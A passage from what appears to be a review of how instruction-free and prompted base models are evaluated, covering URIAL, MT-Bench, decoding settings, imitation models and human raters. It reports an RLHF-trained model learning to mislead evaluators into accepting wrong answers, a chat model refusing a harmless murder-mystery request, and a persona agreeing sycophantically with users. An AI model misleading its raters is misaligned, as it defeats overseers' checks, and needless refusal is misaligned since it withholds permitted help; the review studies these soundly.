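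The Arena Hard lead is weak evidence. Another of the researchers' models had a win rate of 50.2% even though its text ran past the token limit, and they dismissed that score as unrealistic. GPT-4o mini also wrote the articles' new endings, and a GPT-4 judge may favour that style.

The 40-point gap on IFEval doesn't measure the effect of leaving out instructions either. The model trained on Magpie's instruction dialogues scored only 2.6 points higher than the one trained on articles. The Magpie model isn't a matched baseline, because both its data and its training method differed, but its low score suggests that most of Meta's advantage came from something other than the presence of instructions, such as more data or training aimed at precise requirements. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), carefully chosen subsets of a dataset improved knowledge and answer quality, but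 the full dataset gave better results on IFEval, which also suggests that the amount of data matters.

Chatterjee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the finding about training on responses alone "requires further validation". Running IFEval and IFBench on a response-tuned model and its matched baseline would provide some validation with little effort, since a program scores all the answers.

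## Prompted base models, equal on one benchmark and behind on another

Response tuning removes the instructions from training. Some researchers have skipped the training altogether and used only a prompt to make a base model behave like an assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found that two of three base models prompted this way scored higher than their developers' own chat versions. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on another benchmark and added six base models. Each of the nine chat versions scored higher overall than its prompted base model, usually by a wide margin.

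### A prompt with three polished answers

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it can be given a text that a helpful answer would naturally continue. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of this kind, 671 words (1,011 tokens) long, and called it URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". It first describes a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with each query and each answer under its own heading. It then gives some rules, which they adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt, and three queries with answers. The user's query comes last, and the model writes the answer.

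The three example queries ask how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT. The answer on energy opens with a greeting, restates the question, describes five sources in a numbered list, and ends with a summary and an offer of more help. The answer on torture is a refusal that suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft.

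Polished examples raised helpfulness more than plain ones. Llama-2-7B scored 3.05 out of 5 for helpfulness with only the headings and no examples, 3.32 with a few plainly written examples, and 3.98 with examples chosen from a collection of 800,000 to resemble each new query. With URIAL's three fixed, polished examples, it scored 4.22. The exact choice of examples mattered less. When Lin and colleagues swapped in three others for Mistral-7B, its average score over all aspects went from 4.63 to 4.64.

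### Parity on just-eval-instruct

These scores come from just-eval-instruct, the benchmark used for the JustEval ratings of response-tuned models described earlier. It has 1,000 prompts: 420 from AlpacaEval, 300 from LIMA's test set, 80 from MT-Bench and 200 that test safety. GPT-4 rates responses to the 800 non-safety prompts on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT rates the safety of responses to the other 200.

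| Base model | Helpfulness, URIAL | Helpfulness, chat version | Safety, URIAL | Safety, chat version | Average of six aspects, URIAL | Average of six aspects, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.57 | 4.36 | 4.92 | 4.75 | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.72 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.29 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 4.47 |

Llama-2-7B had a lower average score than its chat version, and safety accounts for about 90% of the difference. On helpfulness alone, all three prompted models scored higher than their instruction-tuned counterparts. Adding five more examples raised Llama-2-7B's safety score to 4.97 but lowered its helpfulness score to 4.08.

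The chat versions were not very strong baselines. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, on the grounds that such stories might cause distress, and GPT-4 gave that response 1 out of 5 for helpfulness. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrongly answered that Facebook's parent company had not changed its name, while the prompted base model answered correctly. Lin and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases don't show how often such failures happened.

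The prompt also includes rules to write well-structured, detailed and engaging answers, and the judge, GPT-4, scores clarity, depth and engagement. This overlap could have raised the averages a little, but it's a less obvious explanation for the prompted models' lead in helpfulness.

Lin and colleagues wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still require tuning, and they did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for it.

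### Three-quarters of the human votes were ties

Lin and colleagues also showed people pairs of responses to 100 of the prompts. For Mistral-7B, people preferred the URIAL response in 20.0% of comparisons and the chat version's in 8.9%, and called the other 71.1% ties. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%.

URIAL's win rates were therefore about 56% and 54%. If each prompt received one verdict, the standard errors are about 2.5 points, so the results are consistent with anything from an even split to a lead of roughly ten points. They are fairly good evidence that people didn't prefer the chat versions by much on these prompts. But there were so many ties that the prompts may just have been too easy to reveal a difference between the models.

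The human verdicts agreed with the GPT-based ones 87.8% of the time. Ties inflate this figure too. If two judges each voted at random, with the same shares of wins, ties and losses as the people who compared the Mistral models, they would agree on 55% of pairs. Corrected for chance, the agreement would be about 0.73 out of 1, which is still good.

### MT-Bench and its follow-up questions

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which was designed to test conversation as well as single answers. It has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and extracting information from a text. Each question has a follow-up, which the model answers with the first question and its own first answer still in its context. GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10.

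Many of the follow-ups make no sense without the first turn. In one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, the model is given f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and has to find f(2), which is 0. It then has to find a value of x that makes f(x) = 0, so a correct first answer already provides one.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also show a base model failing at this. They asked LLaMA-13B what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and it correctly answered that the money supply increases. When they then asked for three ways this affects daily life, the model gave three versions of "increasing the money supply".

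Just-eval-instruct doesn't test follow-ups. Lin and colleagues argued that URIAL can handle them, since one can add the earlier conversation to the prompt as further examples. Their evidence was one conversation, in which Llama-2-7B gave a recipe for a Bloody Mary, suggested variations and proposed names for the drink. One of the variations wrongly listed beef broth as "a different type of tomato juice".

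The table gives the MT-Bench scores that Zhao and colleagues reported, some of which they took from URIAL's code repository. Each cell lists the score with URIAL first and the chat version's score second.

| Base model | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
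| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. URIAL led on first answers for two base models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two for which Lin and colleagues reported parity. These leads are small enough to be chance. If scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two unrelated averages over 80 questions would have a standard error of about 0.4. The deficits of one to four points elsewhere in the table are much harder to attribute to chance.

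MT-Bench also separates good models more widely than just-eval-instruct does. On just-eval-instruct, Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 4.79, a difference of about 1% of the four-point range (4.5% on helpfulness alone). On MT-Bench's first questions they scored 7.61 and 8.96, a difference of 15% of the nine-point range. Because just-eval-instruct barely separates a prompted Llama-2-70B from GPT-4, a tie on it is weak evidence that two models are equally helpful.

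The mix of tasks may have contributed as well, since a quarter of MT-Bench is coding and mathematics. Llama-3-70B with URIAL trailed its chat version in all eight categories, by about 3.5 points in coding, mathematics and extraction and by 1 to 2 points in the others. But GPT-4's base model trailed by 4 points in the humanities and by less than 1 in mathematics, so hard technical questions can't be the whole explanation.

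### Newer chat versions were harder to match

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the first-answer score of the 70-billion-parameter base model prompted with URIAL rose from 7.61 to 7.71, while the score of Meta's chat version rose from 7.37 to 8.96. URIAL went from slightly ahead to well behind almost entirely because the chat version improved so much.

With URIAL, the Mistral-7B base model scored 0.18 points above the chat model in the first version and 1.07 points below it in the second. Of this 1.25-point change, 0.75 came from the chat model's higher score and 0.50 from the prompted base model's lower score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples to put in the prompt may differ between base models, and Lin and colleagues chose theirs before most of these models existed.

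A comparison with a released baseline therefore depends heavily on the baseline's release year. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that the comparison is also unfair, because an instruction-tuned model has learned from far more data than the few examples in a base model's prompt.

Later research on prompting has not always used stronger tuned models for comparison. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) compares its results on AlpacaEval and just-eval-instruct with those of Llama-2-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. URIAL did best in this setting, with single requests and tuned models from 2023.

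### Why the second answers were worse

Averaged over the nine base models, URIAL trailed by 0.84 points on first answers and 2.04 on second answers. For Llama-3-70B, second answers account for almost three-quarters of the difference in overall score.

Zhao and colleagues suspected the prompt was the cause, because none of its examples contains a follow-up. They had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each example, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept URIAL's original single-turn examples and added three two-turn ones, with a heading above each group, the score was 6.71. The chat version scored 7.73, so this prompt closed 58% of the gap. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the best prompt closed 46%.

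Adding more single-turn examples improved first answers up to about 20 or 30 examples, but second answers got worse and eventually fell below those of a base model with no examples. The researchers attribute this decline to the model copying the style of the examples, each of which answers one query and stops.

Instruction tuning on the same kind of data did not have this problem. Zhao and colleagues took examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 single-turn pairs generated with GPT-4 Turbo, and either put them in the prompt or tuned the base model on them. The tuned model is a much more closely matched baseline than the developer's chat version.

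Prompting and tuning did about equally well on first answers with Mistral-7B-v0.2 up to 50 examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better at 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to reach prompting's best score. Tuning did better on second answers and kept improving with more data, even though that data contained no follow-ups.

Prompting can match instruction tuning for single requests and very small datasets. The difference in follow-ups can't come only from multi-turn conversations in the training data, because a model tuned on single exchanges also did better than a prompted one.

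Response-tuned models may or may not have the same weakness in conversation. Their weights change, as in instruction tuning, but their training never includes a user's turn. The Stanford and Korean researchers compared helpfulness on single requests, so their win rates and ratings can't settle the question. If response-tuned models do have this weakness, a win rate of 43% would understate how far behind they are in conversation.

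### Decoding settings

Zhao and colleagues found that some of URIAL's apparent success came from how the model picked its tokens. Three settings matter here. The temperature T controls how random the choice is:

p(token) ∝ e^(score / T)

At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it learned in training, and as the temperature approaches 0, it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Top-p can exclude the least likely tokens, and a repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

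MT-Bench normally sets the temperature by question category and applies no repetition penalty, while URIAL's code uses greedy decoding and a penalty of 1.15. With URIAL's decoding settings but no examples, the base Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 when prompted with URIAL. The base model's score depended strongly on the temperature, while Mistral's chat version scored about the same at every setting.

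Random sampling is riskier for a base model because more of the tokens it might pick would take the response off course. Suppose that at each step a base model gives a 1% probability to such a token, like the start of a new query. At T = 1, about 63% of 100-token responses would include at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Greedy decoding would never choose one. Tuning appears to remove much of this risk, and the URIAL prompt removes some of it. With URIAL, the score was stable except at T = 1 with no tokens excluded.

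This fits the Stanford experiment with three hand-written rules, in which dropping the rule against repetition cut the win rate from 24% to 14%. In both cases, a simple change to how the model picks tokens produced part of the improvement that one might credit to examples or training.

The decoding settings don't make Lin and colleagues' comparison obviously unfair. They used greedy decoding for every model. Only the base models had a repetition penalty, but the chat versions seem not to need one. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between URIAL and a base model that samples at random to the three examples.

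The examples matter more than the MT-Bench scores of 6.61 and 7.00 suggest. On AlpacaEval, the same base model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 2.9% with no examples and 8.2% with URIAL, almost three times as high. With ten random examples from SkillMix, it rose to 14.9%.

### Prompts that contain only answers

Prompting a base model with example answers but no questions resembles response tuning but involves no training. Zhao and colleagues tried this with URIAL's three examples and with a set of six. They also tried questions without answers and various ways of pairing questions with the wrong answers. The scores are for first answers on MT-Bench.

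| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 5.53 | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 7.02 | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Each answer under another example's question | 5.04 | 5.59 | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 4.63 | 6.26 | 5.49 |
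| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 1.50 | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 7.43 | 6.95 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone gave 83% to 89% of the improvement that full question-and-answer pairs gave over no examples, but with six, they gave only about half. Perhaps the questions become more useful with more examples because the model has more pairs from which to learn what a fitting answer looks like.

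The six-example comparison favours the full pairs, however. Zhao and colleagues chose the three extra examples by adding candidate question-answer pairs to the prompt one at a time and keeping those that gave the highest scores on MT-Bench's own first questions. The search used a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, but the same questions. It therefore picked examples that worked well as pairs on this test, and nobody ran a similar search for answers alone. Six randomly chosen examples would give a fairer estimate of what the questions add.

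Pairing answers with the wrong questions lowered the score more than leaving the questions out. With Llama-3.1-8B and six examples, moving each answer to another question lowered the score to 2.13, not far above the minimum of 1. The models clearly use the link between question and answer when the prompt contains one, and will copy a wrong one. When the prompt omits the link, they seem to rely on what they learned in pretraining, which works fairly well.

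An and colleagues ran a similar test in their study of response tuning. They took a version of URIAL with four examples, one of them a refusal, and deleted the queries. They tested this prompt, which they called URIAL-R, with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on all 1,000 prompts of just-eval-instruct. Its scores were similar to URIAL's on all six aspects, including safety, and well above those of a prompt with no examples.

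Neither test removed the questions completely. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's answers to start by rephrasing the question; the answer on energy, for example, opens by introducing some of the most common types of renewable energy. URIAL-R also keeps the sentence explaining that users' queries and the assistant's answers appear under separate headings. The Stanford group checked for restated questions by editing them out of the training data. The same check would be easy here, since only three or four answers would need editing.

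Both tests also compare two prompts. On MT-Bench's first questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83 with the answers-only prompt, 6.95 with URIAL and 8.27 in Meta's chat version. URIAL-R can match URIAL and still be well behind a released chat model.

### Multi-turn tests since then

A model may score low on the second turn of MT-Bench because it is bad at follow-ups, because it is building on its own poor first answer, or because the second question is harder. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates conversational ability from general ability.

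Their test takes a request from AlpacaEval and puts up to seven related requests before it, each answered by GPT-4 Turbo. Every model therefore sees the same conversation, and a bad early answer can't spoil a later one. A judge then compares the model's final response with its response to the request alone. A win rate of 50% means the conversation made no difference overall, and a lower rate means it made the responses worse.

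Most current chat models do worse with the conversation than without it. GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 47.6% against its own single-turn responses, and GPT-5 Chat and Llama 3.1 8B both had 40.2%. These two models differ widely in general ability: against GPT-4 Turbo's single-turn responses, GPT-5 Chat won 83.5% of comparisons and Llama 3.1 8B won 18.7%. Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B did better with the conversation, with a win rate of 53.2% against its own single-turn responses.

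Training on multi-turn conversations helps. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, had a win rate of 30.1% after instruction tuning on mostly single exchanges. Training on another 10,000 synthetic conversations raised this to 42.9% but lowered its IFEval score from 81.3 to 76.7. Adding 20,000 conversations to the later preference training raised the win rate from 35.0% to 44.2% without a similar drop on IFEval. *AIR* (2025) reports that multi-turn preference data gave a marginal gain of 0.7 on MT-Bench's second turn and none on single-turn benchmarks.

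Weakness in conversation is therefore not unique to prompted base models. An instruction-tuned baseline may also have a large weakness there, and single-turn tests would miss it in both. Graf and colleagues tested chat models and tuned versions of Olmo, but their test would need no new prompts to run on a prompted base model or a response-tuned one.

The new test wouldn't replace MT-Bench's follow-ups. Each of its final requests makes sense by itself, so a model could ignore the earlier conversation without scoring lower. Researchers would still need follow-ups to test whether a model can revise its own answer, for example by rewriting its blog post so that every sentence starts with A.

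## Imitation models, which raters found equal and task tests did not

Several studies of models trained without instructions check automatic judges against human ratings, but people can overlook serious faults too. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned open models to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and coding, however, these models did no better than their base models.

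The study tests how much we can learn from human votes about two models that sound alike. It doesn't test whether a model needs to be trained on instructions, because these models had ordinary instruction tuning.

### Training models to sound like ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers from the web, including about 50,000 conversations shared on ShareGPT and 27,000 answers from a research dataset. They used up to 150 million tokens of this material to tune GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA.

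About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They could prefer one answer or call the two equal. The researchers left out coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't reliably review the answers.

The 70% figure counts every tie as a success. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate could be anywhere from 35% (all ties) to 70% (no ties). The result therefore doesn't show that raters preferred the imitation model, but they clearly found it competitive.

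The table compares changes in style with scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions. The last row is for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Base LLaMA | Tuned on ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
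| Natural Questions score | 20 | 15 | 31 |

(For the style measures, the last column compares ChatGPT with a second set of its own answers.)

The tuned model used lists almost exactly when ChatGPT did and sounded just as confident, but its factual score moved further away from ChatGPT's. In one of the paper's examples, both models were asked how one machine learning algorithm improves on another, and both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was completely wrong. A crowd worker would need to know the field, or read about it for a good while, to notice that the answer was wrong.

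The imitation models seem to have needed little data to sound like ChatGPT. With 20 million tokens, 99% of their answers already had an authoritative tone, and people's ratings soon stopped improving as the researchers added more data. List use kept rising, from 50% to 81%, but the ratings didn't rise to match. This suggests that tone mattered more to the raters than lists did, but Gudibande and colleagues didn't vary the two separately.

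The score may have fallen from 20 to 15 partly because the scoring accepted only exact matches. A model that has learned to chat can lose marks for putting a correct answer in a sentence. Tuning the same model on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs raised its score to 27. So few pairs are unlikely to have taught it most of the facts in the test, and it probably learned to give facts it already had in the expected form. But tuning on the broad set of ChatGPT's answers did not improve the score on any benchmark, while using a larger base model raised scores substantially.

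The argument also has a gap, because the researchers compared ratings on one set of prompts with accuracy on others. If the 255 prompts that people saw were easier, the imitation model could have been about as accurate as ChatGPT on them. To show that people miss errors, the researchers would have to check the answers those people rated.

### Which faults raters notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave several models a hidden instruction to answer either confidently or cautiously, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The researchers told the workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and also checked a sample of the answers themselves.

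| Style of answer | Errors according to crowd workers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If everything the workers marked was a real error, they caught about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in confident ones. The researchers' sample had roughly 60 answers in each style, so the exact shares are uncertain. The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't neutral judges. But the difference between 2% and 25% is too large for either problem to explain easily.

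In a separate experiment, one group of workers marked answers for ten kinds of fault, and another group gave the same answers an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, much more than factual errors did.

One result from this experiment is more encouraging for response tuning. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. People rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Raters therefore almost always caught answers to the wrong request, which is the failure one would expect from a model whose training never linked requests to responses.

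In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, which removes most of the doubt about which answers were wrong. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, such as correctly, with about three major factual errors, or at half the usual length. They then edited the answers where necessary. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The judges were 377 crowd workers and 20 "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no special knowledge of the topics.

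They turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a difference in ratings implies a chance of winning:

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Crowd workers' judgments gave correct answers an Elo rating of 1,091 and answers with major errors 1,025, which implies that the correct answer would win only 59% of the time. The experts' ratings of 1,162 and 892 imply 83%.

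Crowd raters scored short answers lower than false ones. A correct answer of about 50 words had a rating of 970, so it would lose to a 100-word answer with several major errors 58% of the time. The experts would choose the short correct answer 69% of the time. They judged only 200 comparisons in total, so these percentages are rough.

Preference training can make the problem worse because it rewards a model for answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long passage was correct, with a bonus for being right. They approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained using public votes, though its accuracy hardly improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

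This matters for comparisons with a released baseline, which has often had preference training. If people prefer the released model to a response-tuned one, that may be partly because it is more convincing, and their votes could then exaggerate the difference in usefulness.

### How far this applies to response tuning

The imitation models failed mainly because LLaMA knew less than ChatGPT, and copying ChatGPT's answers didn't supply the missing knowledge. A response-tuned model and its matched baseline start from the same base model, so neither starts out knowing less than the other. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation works well between groups with equally good base models. The Korean study fits this conclusion, since its capability tests showed no consistent loss from leaving out the instructions.

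A gap in accuracy could still arise from the format of the answers. Suppose many of the training responses contain a list of five items. An instruction-tuned model can learn not to give such a list when a question has only one answer. A response-tuned model asked who invented the telephone might start a list anyway and add four false names to complete it. Nobody has shown that this happens often, but capability tests would mostly miss it, because multiple-choice questions don't let the model choose the form of its answer.

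Raters could miss it too. Suppose the response-tuned model makes a factual error on 20% more of the prompts than its baseline, the models are otherwise equal, and a rater who notices an error always picks the other answer. With the detection rates from Hosking and colleagues' experiment:

win rate = 50% − ½ × 20% × share of errors noticed

This gives 47.9% for ordinary answers and 49.1% for confident ones. Either figure would look like near-parity.

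Small departures from the request are also easier to miss than answers to the wrong request. In the Korean study, raters accepted nearly all of a response-tuned Llama model's answers, but on other prompts the model missed more requirements than its baseline. This resembles the imitation study's result, although the gap is far smaller.

Comparing two matched models also would not reveal a fault that both share. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a weak model on a stronger model's answers can teach it to guess, because it is trained to state facts it hasn't learned. Both of An and colleagues' models could have picked up this habit, since their version of Alpaca contains answers from GPT-4.

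The human ratings are therefore good evidence that response-tuned models address the right request in a suitable form, but much weaker evidence that their answers are as accurate as those of instruction-tuned models. Fact-checking both models' answers to the same few hundred prompts would help settle the question of accuracy.

### Lay raters and experts since 2025

Recent studies still find large differences between ordinary raters and trained ones. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers' ratings of summaries with experts' ratings. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.02 for coherence and −0.35 for consistency. Gemma 3, a language model, reached 0.65 with the same experts on consistency.

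Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied a fault that is harder to define than a factual error. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Both versions were comforting, but the friend version was 13 percentage points more likely to agree with the poster's explanation of what had gone wrong, and less likely to suggest another way to see the situation.

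For a sample of 90 replies, 94 lay raters looked for such agreement and rated each reply's helpfulness. By majority vote, they detected 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, they gave the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. The difference was within the half-point margin the researchers had set in advance, so the two versions passed a formal test of equal helpfulness even though they treated the writers' problems differently.

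The lay raters may still have been right about helpfulness. Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone who has been treated badly can be the right response, and they didn't measure how the replies affected anyone. Their two trained raters also agreed only moderately on this behaviour (0.40, against 0.80 for comforting). The three communication experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) disagreed often enough that the researchers advise against treating expert ratings as the truth.

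### Whether people succeed with a model's help

Another way to measure helpfulness is to give people a task and see whether a model helps them do it. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 programmers, mostly students, spend 35 minutes on coding tasks. Some worked without a model, and the others used one of seven models, either in a chat window or as an autocomplete tool.

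Programmers without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster, those with the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama 64 seconds faster, and those with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama 10 seconds slower. Only the GPT-3.5 difference was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks completed.

The programmers rated the larger CodeLlama less helpful than the smaller one (3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2), although chat users finished tasks about 23% faster with the larger one. They also accepted a smaller share of the larger model's autocomplete suggestions (5%, compared with 9%), though that difference could be chance. Its chat answers took about ten seconds to appear instead of five, and many users of its autocomplete complained that the suggestions ignored their existing code. These problems make the low ratings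 understandable, but the ratings didn't measure how quickly people finished.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) was a larger trial. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of common medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care they needed. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual methods, mostly a search engine or a health website. Each group produced 600 responses.

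| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models' advantage disappeared in two steps. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. People then often failed to pick the right suggestion from those they received. The missing conditions accounted for about 26 percentage points of the loss, and people's choices accounted for at least another 31.

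None of the tests of response-tuned models described so far would detect either problem, because each prompt already contains all the information the model gets. A helpful medical assistant has to ask about missing symptoms and make its main suggestion clear. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at this. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but these did better than real people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

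Outside medicine, *ChatBench* (2025) reports a similar problem with benchmark questions. Even a formula combining people's accuracy without help and the model's accuracy alone could not reliably predict how well people would do when using the model.

Measuring people's success isn't a perfect test of equality either. On their own, the three medical models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases, but each group of people using them did so in less than 34.5%. If people use two models poorly, their results can hide a difference between the models. Small trials are also noisy. Task times in the programming study had a standard deviation of about 153 seconds, so with 30 people using each of two models, the standard error of the difference would be about 40 seconds, or a tenth of the time a task took. Such a trial would probably not detect a 10% slowdown caused by a response-tuned model.

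### When there is no right answer

One can object that all these cases involve facts, code or diagnoses, where the quality of an answer doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. Someone who asks for a birthday poem or a name for a cat mostly wants something they like. If people like two models' poems equally, the models may be equally helpful for that request. On this view, preference is part of helpfulness rather than a stand-in for it.

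This seems right for many of the requests people make, and research on creative writing supports it. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that when quality isn't a matter of correctness, judges may disagree because they read a text differently, and that researchers shouldn't treat all such disagreement as noise. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), one group of mostly lay readers valued varied vocabulary and readable prose, while another, mostly experts, cared more about how a story developed its themes.

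Whose preferences matter depends on who will read the output. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the preferences of 28 readers who had graduate training in writing with those of 516 other college-educated readers. When a model was given only a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing, but the general readers preferred the AI's. A developer of an app for casual stories could reasonably rely on the general readers' preferences.

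Surface features can sway trained readers too. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that both groups preferred the AI's text after the model had been fine-tuned on books, possibly because the fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts had used to recognise it.

An even vote can also hide differences in taste. On writing quality, the general readers' agreement with each other was only 0.08, close to chance. An even vote could therefore come from two groups of readers who each clearly prefer a different model, in which case replacing one model with the other would disappoint many users. Researchers could test for this by having each person judge many pairs and checking whether that person keeps choosing the same model.

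Many creative requests also have parts that can be checked. A birthday poem should include the right name, and if the user asked for four lines, it should have four. To evaluate a response-tuned model, it would make sense to use votes to decide which poem people like, count separately how many of those requirements each poem meets, and check the facts in answers to factual questions.

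## Chatbot Arena and the votes of the public

The best-known public votes on chat models come from Chatbot Arena, the website whose ranking Dubois and colleagues used to check AlpacaEval. The research group LMSYS opened it in spring 2023. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Voters write their own prompts and don't know which models they are comparing, so the site avoids some weaknesses of a fixed benchmark. It has rarely included models trained without instructions, though one base model took part in 2023.

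### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting procedure. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer or choosing "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Raw win rates would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts every result from the difference between two strengths:

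p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B. The software fits the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

LMSYS first used Elo ratings, as in chess, and switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The published numbers still use the chess scale, on which a win rate corresponds to a gap in points:

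gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

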